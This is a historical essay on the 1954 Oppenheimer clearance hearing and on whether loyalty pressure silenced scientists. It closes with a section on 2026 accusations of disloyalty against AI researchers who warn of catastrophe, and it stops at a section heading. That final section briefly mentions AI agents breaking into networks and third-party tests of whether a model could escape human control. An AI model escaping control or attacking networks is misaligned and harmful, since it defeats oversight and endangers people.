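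Six of the AEC's eight witnesses talked mainly about Oppenheimer's advice and his influence over other scientists. They were the physicists Edward Teller and Luis Alvarez, two chemists from the University of California, an Air Force general and the Air Force's former chief scientist. Only Pash and William Borden, whose letter had set off the case, concentrated on Communism and espionage. Ernest Lawrence was due to testify but withdrew because of illness, but the board received an interview in which he said that Oppenheimer "should never again have anything to do with the forming of policy".

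Teller's testimony became the most famous. Shortly before he appeared, Robb had shown him a dossier of unfavourable items about Oppenheimer. Teller said he considered Oppenheimer loyal, but had thoroughly disagreed with him on many issues and often found his actions "exceedingly hard to understand". He said he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When the board asked whether Oppenheimer should have a clearance, Teller replied that if it was a question of "wisdom or judgement, as demonstrated by actions since 1945", then "one would be wiser not to grant clearance".

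Teller addressed whether Oppenheimer had given good advice, although a clearance was supposed to depend on whether a person could be trusted with secrets. He did not accuse Oppenheimer of lying, leaking or seeing Communists. He also chose 1945 as his starting date, which left out nearly everything in the older charges, including the Chevalier incident.

### The Gray Board's report

The board reported on 27 May. Gray and Morgan voted against restoring the clearance, and Evans voted for it. The majority found 20 of the 24 charges true or substantially true, but they also called Oppenheimer a loyal citizen and credited him with "a high degree of discretion" in keeping secrets. TIME's *A Matter of Character* called the report a stunning blow softened by the finding of loyalty.

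The majority gave four reasons for their decision. They found that Oppenheimer's continuing conduct and associations showed a serious disregard for the security system, and that other people could influence him in ways that might endanger the country. They found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise a doubt about whether he should take part in future work. They also found that he had been less than candid several times in his testimony.

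The majority rejected the gravest allegations about the hydrogen bomb, finding that Oppenheimer had neither openly opposed the project after Truman's order nor refused to cooperate in it. But they decided that if he had supported it enthusiastically, the work would have gone ahead with "considerably more vigor", and that, "whatever the motivation, the security interests of the United States were affected." They also wrote that nobody should be tried for his opinions. Garrison replied that they had done just that, and asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might measure his enthusiasm for its policies. The majority could have answered that an adviser who quietly discourages a program can do real damage to it. However, they had found no evidence that Oppenheimer had done this, and had criticised him instead for what he had not said.

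Evans wrote the board's only opinion in Oppenheimer's favour, a short dissent. He argued that the AEC had known most of the charges when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and that Oppenheimer had since become less of a risk. He wrote that refusing clearance would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". According to Polenberg, Evans's first draft was so poor that Robb, the lawyer who had presented the case against Oppenheimer, rewrote it.

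### How Nichols changed the grounds

Oppenheimer could have appealed to the AEC's review board. Garrison skipped that step and asked to argue the case before the commissioners in person. They allowed him only a written brief, which he filed on 7 June.

Five days later Nichols, who had signed the letter of charges, sent the commissioners his own recommendation, which Robb helped him write. He agreed that Oppenheimer should not have his clearance back, but he changed the reasons. He wrote that his finding did not rest on Oppenheimer's opinions, and that he had considered the hydrogen bomb testimony only as evidence of whether Oppenheimer told the truth. Polenberg thinks that neither Nichols nor Robb really considered Oppenheimer blameless over the bomb, and that they feared alienating scientists, who were already protesting.

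Nichols was harsher than the board on everything else. He called Oppenheimer "a Communist in every sense except that he did not carry a party card". The board had found a lack of candour, but Nichols concluded that Oppenheimer had probably told Pash the truth in 1943 and lied under oath in 1954. Nichols did not show the document to Garrison, who first read it when the AEC published it with its decision, when it was too late to respond.

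The commissioners were by then preparing to publish the testimony, although Gray had assured witnesses more than thirty times that the AEC would not take the initiative in releasing any of it. On 15 June the government published 992 pages, leaving out the classified passages. The official excuse was that commissioner Eugene Zuckert had lost part of the transcript on a train, but the AEC had discussed publication four days before he lost it and voted for it a day after getting it back. Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who had drafted the letter of charges and later resigned, wrote in 1977 that a bug had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying publication would devastate Oppenheimer's image, and that Strauss hoped publishing would win over wavering commissioners.

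Oppenheimer's side had gone to the press first. On the opening day, Garrison gave the charges and Oppenheimer's reply to The New York Times because he expected Senator McCarthy to break the story. The release embarrassed the board but did not expose any witness. The Federation of American Scientists reported in its newsletter that members of Congress's atomic energy committee criticised the release, and that two of them said the hearing should have been public too if the record was to be public.

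### The commissioners decide

On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that it had voted four to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. He needed the clearance only for his consulting contract, which was due to expire about a day and a half later.

In the majority opinion, Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell found that Oppenheimer had "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and associations with Communists that went "far beyond the tolerable limits of prudence" (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). They listed six examples of falsehood, beginning with the story he told Pash, and said it was still unclear which version of it was true. They also said that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb, and that neither they nor the Gray Board had attached importance to it. This was misleading, because the Gray Board had made his conduct over the bomb one of its four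 reasons for finding against him.

The hydrogen bomb also raised a question about Oppenheimer's honesty. He had testified that his advisory committee was "surprisingly unanimous" about the weapon in October 1949. Glenn Seaborg, a member who was abroad, had written to him before the meeting that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the weapon but could not conclude that the country should not make it. Oppenheimer did not mention the letter in his report. That omission was the most damaging of the six examples after the Pash story.

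| | Gray Board, 27 May | Nichols, 12 June | AEC, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 2–1 against clearance | Against clearance | 4–1 against clearance |
| Loyalty | Found him loyal | Called him a Communist in all but the party card | Three commissioners did not rest their decision on disloyalty; a fourth called him disloyal |
| Hydrogen bomb | His conduct was one of four reasons | Used only as evidence on his truthfulness | Disclaimed, except for the Seaborg letter |
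| Chevalier incident | Continuing friendship was not acceptable | He probably told the truth in 1943 and lied in 1954 | He lied on one occasion or the other |
| Defence's chance to reply | Hearing and written brief | None | Written brief before Nichols reported, no oral argument |

Zuckert (1954), who also issued his own statement in the *Decision and Opinions*, wrote that no single fact, not even the Chevalier incident, would have decided the case for him, but that the combination of facts did. He had considered letting the contract lapse but thought it impractical, because other agencies relied on the AEC's clearance when they consulted Oppenheimer, and one of the government's science committees had just asked for his help. Campbell, in a separate statement, accepted Nichols's argument that the program could easily do without Oppenheimer, whom the AEC had consulted on only six days since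 he left the General Advisory Committee, and thought him dispensable enough to exclude.

Thomas Murray voted with the majority but wrote his own opinion in the same *Decision and Opinions*. Murray (1954) defended dissent more firmly than anyone else who voted against Oppenheimer. He argued that officials can make mistakes without losing the country's trust, that a scientist has a right to raise moral doubts, and that "Government cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm". He wrote that security rules must never create a "crime of opinion". But he defined loyalty, for anyone in the atomic program, as obedience to the security regulations. Because Oppenheimer had associated with Communists and misled security officers, Murray concluded that "he was disloyal." Under this definition, a man who had never leaked anything, and never would, could be disloyal because of his associations.

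Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, disliked Oppenheimer but voted in his favor. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, argued that character and associations matter only if they make a person more likely to give away secrets. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of eleven years, and nothing in the record suggested he had ever given away secrets. Smyth called the Chevalier incident inexcusable, but it was eleven years old and Oppenheimer had done nothing like it since.

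He then went through the other examples. Two of the contradictions depended on a garbled wartime transcript. Another concerned a letter in which Oppenheimer asked for his former student Rossi Lomanitz to be returned to the project, but Oppenheimer had sent it to the same officer he had told about Lomanitz's Communist ties. Oppenheimer's 1949 letter about Bernard Peters defended a scientist's right to a job and did not try to take back Oppenheimer's testimony. Seaborg had said his own letter would probably contain more questions than answers, and he did not object when the committee reviewed its report that December. Apart from Chevalier, Oppenheimer's "persistent" associations consisted of seeing his brother about once a year, a visit from Peters, meeting a few former students at professional gatherings, and running into Lomanitz and David Bohm in the street on his way back from the barber.

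Smyth did not fully answer the concern about Oppenheimer's friendship with Chevalier, which Oppenheimer had kept up after learning how much trouble it could cause. But he was right that the AEC had exaggerated the rest of the case. He thought the security system was a means of protecting secrets and "nothing to worship". Murray thought it was law, which people with access to secrets had to obey even when disobeying did no harm. This disagreement mainly explains their opposite verdicts, since they agreed on most of the facts and both dismissed the charge about the hydrogen bomb.

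### The 2022 order

In 2014 the Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, released the full transcript. Its *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* includes a separate volume showing every passage cut in 1954. According to East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, scholars who spoke to The New York Times found nothing damning in the restored passages and thought they tended to exonerate him.

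On 16 December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision. She concluded that the AEC had "failed to follow its own rules" and that the failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". She also said that later evidence had further confirmed Oppenheimer's loyalty. But she declined to decide whether he should have had a clearance. She wrote that such judgements depend on weighing oral testimony and other evidence in context, which her department should not attempt nearly seventy years later. The order did not declare the charges false or restore the clearance.

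### Did he lose for his advice or for his conduct?

The argument that Oppenheimer lost his clearance because of his advice rests largely on timing and motive. In 1947 the AEC, with Strauss among its commissioners, had cleared him despite nearly all the same facts. His main offence between then and 1953 was opposing a weapon that Strauss wanted. Strauss then chose the board, read reports of the defence's private conversations and voted on the result. The AEC called six witnesses to testify about Oppenheimer's advice, and the Gray Board counted his lack of enthusiasm for the weapon against him. Nichols and the commissioners dropped that ground only after the board's report had caused an uproar among scientists. Oppenheimer's contract was about to expire, so officials could have ended his influence by not consulting him again, as Rabi suggested. His biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin take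 this side, and argue that the case taught scientists that they could not dissent from policy and still expect to serve on government advisory boards.

Defenders of the verdict can point out that both the facts and the standard had changed since 1947. Eisenhower's order had made the test stricter. Oppenheimer had since admitted under oath that he had deceived an officer investigating espionage, and he had gone on seeing Chevalier. Groves, who had admired him enough to appoint him, would no longer clear him. Zuckert, Campbell and Murray all wrote that the hydrogen bomb had played no part in their votes. They may have been protecting themselves, but Murray's long defence of the right to dissent seems sincere. Murray and Zuckert were also Democratic appointees, and Strauss had worried about their votes.

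The historian Barton Bernstein went further in the Stanford Law Review in 1990, arguing that the surprising thing was that Oppenheimer had ever held a high clearance, given his past and his record of evasions, and that the government had protected him for years. Less prominent scientists, such as John Mauchly, had lost theirs over much less.

Oppenheimer always denied that he had been a Communist Party member, and the Gray Board found no evidence that he was one "in the strict sense of the word". In 2002 the historian Gregg Herken argued from newly found documents that he had been. Herken did not think Oppenheimer was a spy, but thought he had something to hide, which might help to explain why he was so quiet after 1954. Others who have studied the files disagree about membership. The evidence on spying is firmer. In 2009 John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, working from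 notes on the KGB's archives, concluded that Soviet intelligence had repeatedly tried to recruit Oppenheimer and had always failed. If Herken is right, Oppenheimer lied to the board about something more important than Chevalier, and the AEC's complaint about his honesty was better founded than the AEC could show, though Borden's charge that he was a Soviet agent would still be false.

The hearing's unfairness weakens some of the findings more than others. The board's conclusion that Oppenheimer was less than candid deserves little weight because it depends partly on how he handled documents that Robb produced without warning. But Oppenheimer admitted his lie to Pash before he knew that Robb had the recording, and he would have had to admit it at a fair hearing too. A fair board applying the 1953 test could reasonably have refused him clearance for that lie and for the friendship that outlasted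 it, or restored his clearance for Smyth's reasons. Without the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb, though, the hearing would almost certainly not have taken place.

Wartime need also explains why Oppenheimer did not lose his clearance over the lie sooner. Groves had ordered the clearance in July 1943 because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". When Groves found out that Oppenheimer was withholding a name from Army investigators, he kept him on because he still needed him to build the bomb. By 1954 the AEC could build its weapons without him.

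## Did the pressure silence the scientists?

Scientists protested within days of the Gray Board's report on Oppenheimer. On 3 June 1954 the Federation of American Scientists called the case a black mark against the administration's security machinery, which it said was "motivated more by the risks of politics than the risks of disclosure", according to the newspaper report *Protest by U.S. Scientists*.

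The American Physical Society moved more carefully. Its council had drafted two statements in advance, one for each outcome, as Physics Today recounts. On 12 June it issued most of the one written for an unfavourable outcome, over the name of its president, Hans Bethe, who had testified for Oppenheimer. The council declined to judge whether Oppenheimer met the AEC's requirements. It objected that the government had asked a man for advice and then charged him with giving it. It warned that advisers who feared the same treatment might offer advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". The statement appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), together with a gloomy joke from the Federation's University of Illinois chapter, which predicted that physicists working for the government would soon be charged with having associated with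 Dr Oppenheimer.

The physicists at Los Alamos took a bigger risk, because they held clearances that the AEC could withdraw. On 7 June Fred Ribe, a physicist three years out of graduate school, wrote a one-page protest to Eisenhower and the commissioners and sent copies to nearly 3,000 mail stops at the laboratory. He collected 282 signatures in a day. The Federation's newsletter soon reported 492, more than half the scientific staff. Jaeggli (2022) puts the final number at 494 in *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*. Another 214 scientists signed a letter from the Argonne laboratory.

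Strauss wrote back that the AEC did not want "yes men", then visited Los Alamos in July, where scientists told him that the hearing had created a very grave morale problem. Jaeggli mentions no reprisals against the signers, and Ribe later led the laboratory's fusion research division. Their large number probably protected them, since the AEC could hardly suspend half the staff of its main weapons laboratory. Individual witnesses were more exposed. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, the FBI considered prosecuting Jerrold Zacharias, an MIT physicist who had testified for Oppenheimer, on a charge of perjury.

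On 5 July the Federation also asked Eisenhower to appoint a board of citizens to reassess the security program. On 16 July its Los Alamos branch handed Strauss six principles, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954) summarises. The branch argued that national security depends on what scientists achieve as well as on what they keep secret, so officials should exclude a talented person only for compelling reasons. It wanted officials to clear anyone they had no reasonable doubt about and to explain any refusal precisely. It also said that guilt by association should not outweigh convincing evidence of loyalty and discretion, that scientists should be free to bring technical and moral arguments to any discussion, and that the regulations should explicitly protect the right to dissent.

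Congress was already rewriting the Atomic Energy Act. The new law let the AEC match the depth of an investigation to the sensitivity of the job, as the Federation had wanted, but it did not protect dissent. In January 1955 Strauss announced that the AEC's laboratory directors thought its clearance procedures were excellent overall and needed only minor improvements.

These protests show that scientists were still willing to criticise the government in public, but they were defending an adviser's right to oppose the hydrogen bomb. The Physical Society's council said that many loyal and competent men had shared his view, but not that the view was right.

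### Teller's isolation

Former colleagues shunned Edward Teller over his testimony when he spent two weeks at Los Alamos in the summer of 1954. He wrote to the physicist Maria Mayer that he had felt like Daniel in the lions' den. He thought I. I. Rabi was the worst of the lions.

On 2 July Teller, the AEC's most damaging witness, told Strauss that he had made "a grave mistake" in implying that a man's opinions could make him a security risk. The Physical Society made the same point. Teller wanted to publish an explanation, but Strauss and Roger Robb talked him out of it. Robb advised that Teller's friends did not need a statement and his enemies would twist one. So officials did keep one scientist on their own side quiet that summer.

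Teller kept his influence despite his colleagues' anger. He still had Strauss's confidence and helped interest the Army in weapons from the new laboratory at Livermore. Other scientists could make him miserable but had no power to take away his access to secrets or officials.

### What people stopped saying

Petitions record only the people who spoke, so finding the others required private interviews. In *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*, the psychologists Jahoda and Cook (1952) describe long conversations that interviewers held in Washington in late 1951 with 70 federal employees of professional rank and 15 university teachers. Most of the federal employees thought some kind of loyalty program necessary, but many had changed their habits. One had burned his old copies of a left-wing magazine. Another took an earlier bus because regular passengers on his usual one discussed politics.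 A third recalled that a year or two before, his colleagues had argued freely about admitting Communist China to the United Nations. If anyone now spoke in favour of it, he said, "I would not believe my ears."

Some respondents listed atomic energy among the subjects a federal employee should avoid. Jahoda and Cook had chosen people who were willing to talk, and warned that their sample did not represent any larger group. Their interviews show how self-censorship worked but not how common it was.

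A much larger survey followed in the spring of 1955, when 155 interviewers working for the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges. Tiede (2022) describes the design in *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind*. Seven questions covered worries, such as whether a student might pass on a warped version of a lecture, and precautions, such as toning down something they had written.

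| Group | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Neither worried nor cautious | About half |
| Worried but not cautious | About a third |
| Worried and cautious | About a sixth |

The survey's sponsor, the Fund for the Republic, had expected worse. Its president, Robert Hutchins, had written in 1954 that the entire teaching profession was intimidated. Two eminent reviewers reached opposite conclusions about whether the results supported him. Nobody had asked the same questions before the loyalty program began, so nobody could tell how much of the worry was new. According to History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom than in McCarthy era*, the sociologist Neil Gross found half a century later that about a third of social scientists felt their academic freedom was under threat, compared with a fifth in 1955, so professors can evidently feel threatened without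 a loyalty program.

The comparisons within the survey are more useful. Professors who were more tolerant of Communists and socialists on campus were more apprehensive. Apprehension also rose with the quality of the college but fell at the very best ones, perhaps because their administrators protected staff better. That explanation would fit Philip Morrison's experience at Cornell, where the president's office absorbed much of the trustees' anger.

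Lazarsfeld and Thielens surveyed social scientists, not physicists, because they assumed social scientists were under greater threat. Physicists talked less about politics in class, but far more of them needed clearances, so the survey's figures could overstate or understate physicists' caution.

### Recruits and visitors

Critics of the security program often predicted that it would drive scientists away from government work. *Too Much Security* (1950), in the Harvard Crimson, reports that the law professor Walter Gellhorn argued that the program had already discouraged many able people, and that some scientists whom the government dismissed had later made important discoveries for other employers. Lloyd Berkner, who ran the Brookhaven laboratory, said in 1954 that once a scientist took up secret work, anyone's irresponsible accusation could destroy his reputation, and each new clearance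 review reopened his whole life. A prudent scientist might therefore avoid any idea that could have a military use.

This is plausible, but neither man said how many people stayed away. The weapons laboratories kept producing new designs and Livermore expanded, so any shortage of talent after 1954 did not stop the arms program. According to the Physics World review of Wang's history, most American scientists actively sought military work or military research money.

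Pressure also reached scientists whose work was not secret. Between June 1952 and the spring of 1954, the Public Health Service revoked or denied support for nearly 30 of them on "political" grounds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Army-McCarthy Hearings and Monmouth* (1954). Expert panels had approved all of their grants on scientific merit. In December 1954, the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science objected to judging people in unclassified research by standards meant for highly secret work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Program Under Attack* (1955) reported that protests over security had drawn headlines away from the science at the association's annual meeting.

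Visa problems are better documented. The McCarran Act of 1950 barred many foreigners on political grounds, and the Federation set up a committee on the problem. *FAS Committee Reports on Visa Situation*, published in Physics Today in June 1952, reports the committee's findings as presented by the physicist Victor Weisskopf. The committee knew of about sixty refusals or indefinite delays and guessed that the true number was at least three times as large. It estimated that at least half of all foreign scientists who wanted to come had some difficulty, and perhaps 70 per cent of the French. The French figure was high because consuls turned away almost anyone who had belonged to a broad association of scientific workers that the Communist physicist Frédéric Joliot had led for a year. Successful applicants often waited four months to more than a year, while invitations to meetings rarely went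 out more than six months ahead.

These estimates were rough, and scientists with visa trouble were the most likely to write to the committee. But some of the refusals are hard to defend. The State Department refused a visa to Mark Oliphant, an Australian who had worked on the American bomb. In May 1954 it turned down Paul Dirac, a British Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who had planned to spend a year at Oppenheimer's institute in Princeton. Three Princeton physicists wrote to The New York Times that if the law meant this in practice, it was "a form of organized cultural suicide". One of them, John Wheeler, was a strong supporter of the hydrogen bomb. The State Department ordered a review in June.

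American physicists also felt free to complain about the visa rules. In January 1953 John Van Vleck, the retiring president of the Physical Society, attacked them in what his audience expected to be a technical talk. He said that if such rules had been in force in 1942, America would not have developed radar or the atomic bomb, according to Uilman's *McCarran Act Hits Science, Van Vleck Tells Physicists*.

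### Qian Xuesen

The best-known loss of talent was Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology. Qian had helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised the Air Force, and applied for American citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 officials withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had been a Communist Party member in the 1930s, which he denied. When he decided to return to China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers detained him for two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date.

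The US government let Qian Xuesen leave in 1955, during talks with Beijing about Americans held in China. From 1956 he led the Chinese missile program, and in 1966 China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. His later career doesn't prove that the FBI was right to worry, because he had been settling in America until he lost his clearance. China would probably have had missiles eventually without him, since the Soviet Union gave it rockets and designs in the late 1950s. His departure probably sped up the Chinese program by some years, and America lost the work he would have done in California.

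Qian's case shows that screening could lead to the loss of talented scientists. But he had not campaigned against any weapon, so his case is not evidence of the consequences scientists faced for giving warnings.

### The campaigns return

The American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 gave scientists a new subject, fallout. Japanese scientists analysed the ash that had sickened a fishing boat's crew. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, used their results to work out that most of the bomb's energy came from ordinary uranium fission, which explained why it produced so much fallout. Officials could not dismiss critics as ignorant of the facts, because anyone with a Geiger counter could measure fallout.

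On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed a few days before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and asked governments to renounce war. Nine of its eleven signers had won Nobel Prizes. The American signers were Einstein, Linus Pauling, the geneticist Hermann Muller and Percy Bridgman, who had defended Condon in 1948. Unlike the petitioners at Los Alamos, none of the four depended on weapons work for a living. Critics still faced some penalty, however. That summer the AEC kept Muller's paper on genetic damage from radiation out of a United Nations conference in Geneva.

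The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference, which brought 22 scientists to Nova Scotia in July 1957. By then testing had become an ordinary public dispute. The Federation's September 1956 newsletter led with the need to control tests. That October, two weeks before a presidential election in which the Democrat Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests, the White House released a defence of the administration's policy. Strauss (1956), in *Memorandum for the President*, wrote that a "distinguished and representative" group of scientists had endorsed it as individuals.

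Pauling began his petition against nuclear tests in May 1957 and collected about 2,000 American signatures within weeks. The following January he presented it to the United Nations with some 9,000 signatures from around the world, including those of four Harvard professors, according to The Harvard Crimson's *University Professors Sign Petition Seeking End to Nuclear Tests*. In 1960, senators demanded that he name the people who had helped gather signatures. He refused, and they did not cite him for contempt, though Congress had cited David Bohm a decade earlier for staying silent.

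Scientists also regained access to the president. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Within weeks Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Its members included Bethe, Rabi, Zacharias and the former AEC commissioner Robert Bacher. All four had testified for Oppenheimer, and three years earlier the FBI had been looking for a way to prosecute Zacharias.

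In 1958 Bethe led a government study of whether America could detect Soviet tests, and that summer Western and Soviet experts in Geneva agreed on a design for a network of control posts. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn for almost three years. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned every test except those underground. Teller testified against it, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

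### Silenced, delayed or moved inside?

Some scientists did fall silent. Oppenheimer did not sign Russell's manifesto, and he turned down an invitation to the first Pugwash conference. In July 1954 he wrote to J. Edgar Hoover to tell him that he was taking his family sailing in the Virgin Islands. A visitor to his institute claimed to have overheard him say that the worst result of the verdict was that the president now got "the wrong advice on the atom". He did not say this in public, though even before the hearing he had preferred advising in private to campaigning. The officials whom Jahoda and Cook interviewed kept quiet in more ordinary ways, and many scientists may have done the same.

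Scientists as a group were not silenced, since many of them spoke in 1953 and 1954, but their campaign against weapons was delayed. Between Truman's order of January 1950 and the manifesto of 1955, American scientists mounted no mass campaign against the hydrogen bomb, while the United States designed, tested and began to stockpile it. When the campaign returned, it won limits on testing but not on the weapon. Loyalty pressure is only one possible cause of the delay. The Federation had shrunk before the worst of the pressure, the Korean War made restraint unpopular, and the scientists who knew most could not discuss secret facts. Then, within a year, fallout gave scientists an issue that frightened the public, and the Senate censured McCarthy in December 1954. The dates alone cannot show which of these changes mattered more.

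Many leading scientists had also moved from public campaigning to inside advice, and they kept advising after the verdict against Oppenheimer. On 29 May 1954, two days after the Gray Board reported, Rabi advised Strauss that America would almost certainly detect any Soviet test in the megaton range, much as he and Fermi had argued in 1949. But only people whom officials would clear could give inside advice, which excluded Oppenheimer and Condon. It also worked only when a president wanted to hear it, as Eisenhower did once Sputnik had embarrassed him. Wang's judgement that scientists gave up their influence by withdrawing into private advice therefore fits the early 1950s better than the years after Sputnik.

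A historian could test these explanations by following the same scientists from 1945 to 1963.

| Evidence | If pressure silenced them | If it delayed them | If they moved inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements on weapons | Fall and stay low | Fall, then recover after 1954 | Fall as committee work rises |
| Private letters | Fear of speaking, and no other outlet | Plans to wait for a better time | Belief that officials listen more to private advice |
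| Secret advice to the government | Becomes blander or stops | Little change | Stays frank |

The letters would matter most, because a count of public statements cannot separate scientists who were afraid to speak from those who had lost interest. The secret advice would directly test the Physical Society's prediction. If advisers had begun to give politically safe answers, the General Advisory Committee's minutes from after 1954 should contain fewer objections to weapons the AEC wanted than its earlier minutes.

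Britain is another useful comparison because it built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs in these years but screened its scientists far less heavily. If British scientists also went quiet between 1950 and 1954, the Cold War itself would explain more of the American lull than the loyalty boards do.

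## Are AI researchers who warn of catastrophe now accused of disloyalty?

A few AI researchers who warn of catastrophe are accused of disloyalty, mostly in social media posts and interviews. Their accusers more often say they serve wealthy donors or their own companies than China. The United States has not revived anything like Truman's loyalty program to judge them. The accusations multiplied in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from a leading AI company.

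### The resignation and the replies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make it do so. He also thought "excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

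Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

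Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called Coxon's post a "psy-op", short for psychological operation, a military term for a planned effort to steer opinion. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, notes that people online now use the word for almost anything that looks staged, so Musk's remark did not by itself tie Coxon to China. Musk evidently did not oppose the policy either, since Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, lists him among the company heads who backed Amodei's call that weekend.

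David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as President Trump's AI adviser but still sat on his science council, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also argued that the lack of such "doomer" groups in China was a sign that someone had manufactured the American campaign. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

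In the same week that the American president said a campaign to restrain AI pleased China, Chinese state media portrayed a proposal to restrain it as a way of keeping China behind. Siegel cites a Global Times article claiming that the American "tech right" really aimed to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. In the same newspaper, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who condemned American talk of a Chinese threat as "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei had given these critics some grounds, because he wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China.

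The Chinese accusation was aimed at American companies and officials. Chinese researchers can raise some of the same dangers at home because their government has adopted some of the same language. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing's AI safety framework, updated in September, now includes the risk of losing control of AI. The co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu has also called for international cooperation on self-improving systems.

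People often confuse three claims about those who want to slow AI down, though each needs different evidence: that their policy would help China, that somebody is using them, and that they are working for China.

### Would slowing down help China?

This is a claim about policy. It can be true even if everyone who wants to slow down is honest and loyal, so defending their motives does not answer it.

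The case for it is strong. Chinese companies are close enough to American ones to benefit from an American pause. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on several tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks took this as a warning that America could lose the race. No American law would bind Moonshot. AI agents can already break into computer networks, so the country that falls behind may face attacks it cannot match. If AI soon does most of the work of building better AI, a small lead could grow quickly, and a country that gave it up might never recover it. If China builds the same dangerous system a few months later, an American pause will only have delayed the danger.

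It would be hard to check that China had paused too. The 1952 proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test relied on the fact that nobody could hide such an explosion, but a data center training a dangerous model looks much the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions.

Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* describes a House hearing at which Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, worried that America would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong. He suspected that China was having no such debate. For years he was mostly right, at least about what Chinese companies published. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent. This has begun to change. Tencent recently published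 an 81-page report on its latest model that included outside tests for extreme risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

Hyams (2026) gives the most direct reply in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI regulation. He points out that Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. He adds that much of their progress has come from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), so they would probably slow down if the Americans did. He also notes that the administration warning about China has let Nvidia sell AI chips there again.

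The gap in computing capacity is his best evidence, since it suggests that America has some time to spare. His point about distillation is weaker, because a follower that copies the leader may not get far ahead of it but can catch up while the leader waits, and Kimi K3 did well despite the shortage of chips. The chip sales show that the administration's policy is inconsistent, but not whether a pause would be safe.

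Amodei's proposal tries to meet the objection by limiting the slowdown to what the American lead allows. That also limits its value, because a six-month lead allows at most six months of extra safety work. A longer slowdown needs Chinese consent, just as the atomic scientists' plan needed Soviet consent in 1946. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted this when he asked for the government's help with "international coordination". Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed the subject at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

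This reflects a disagreement about which danger is greater. In 1949 supporters of the hydrogen bomb could argue that it would protect America even if the Soviets had one too, because nobody feared that the bomb would act on its own. The people who warn about AI think that a system beyond human control would harm both America and China, whichever built it. People who find that unlikely will naturally worry more about China getting ahead, but neither view is evidence of a person's loyalty or disloyalty.

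### Is somebody using them?

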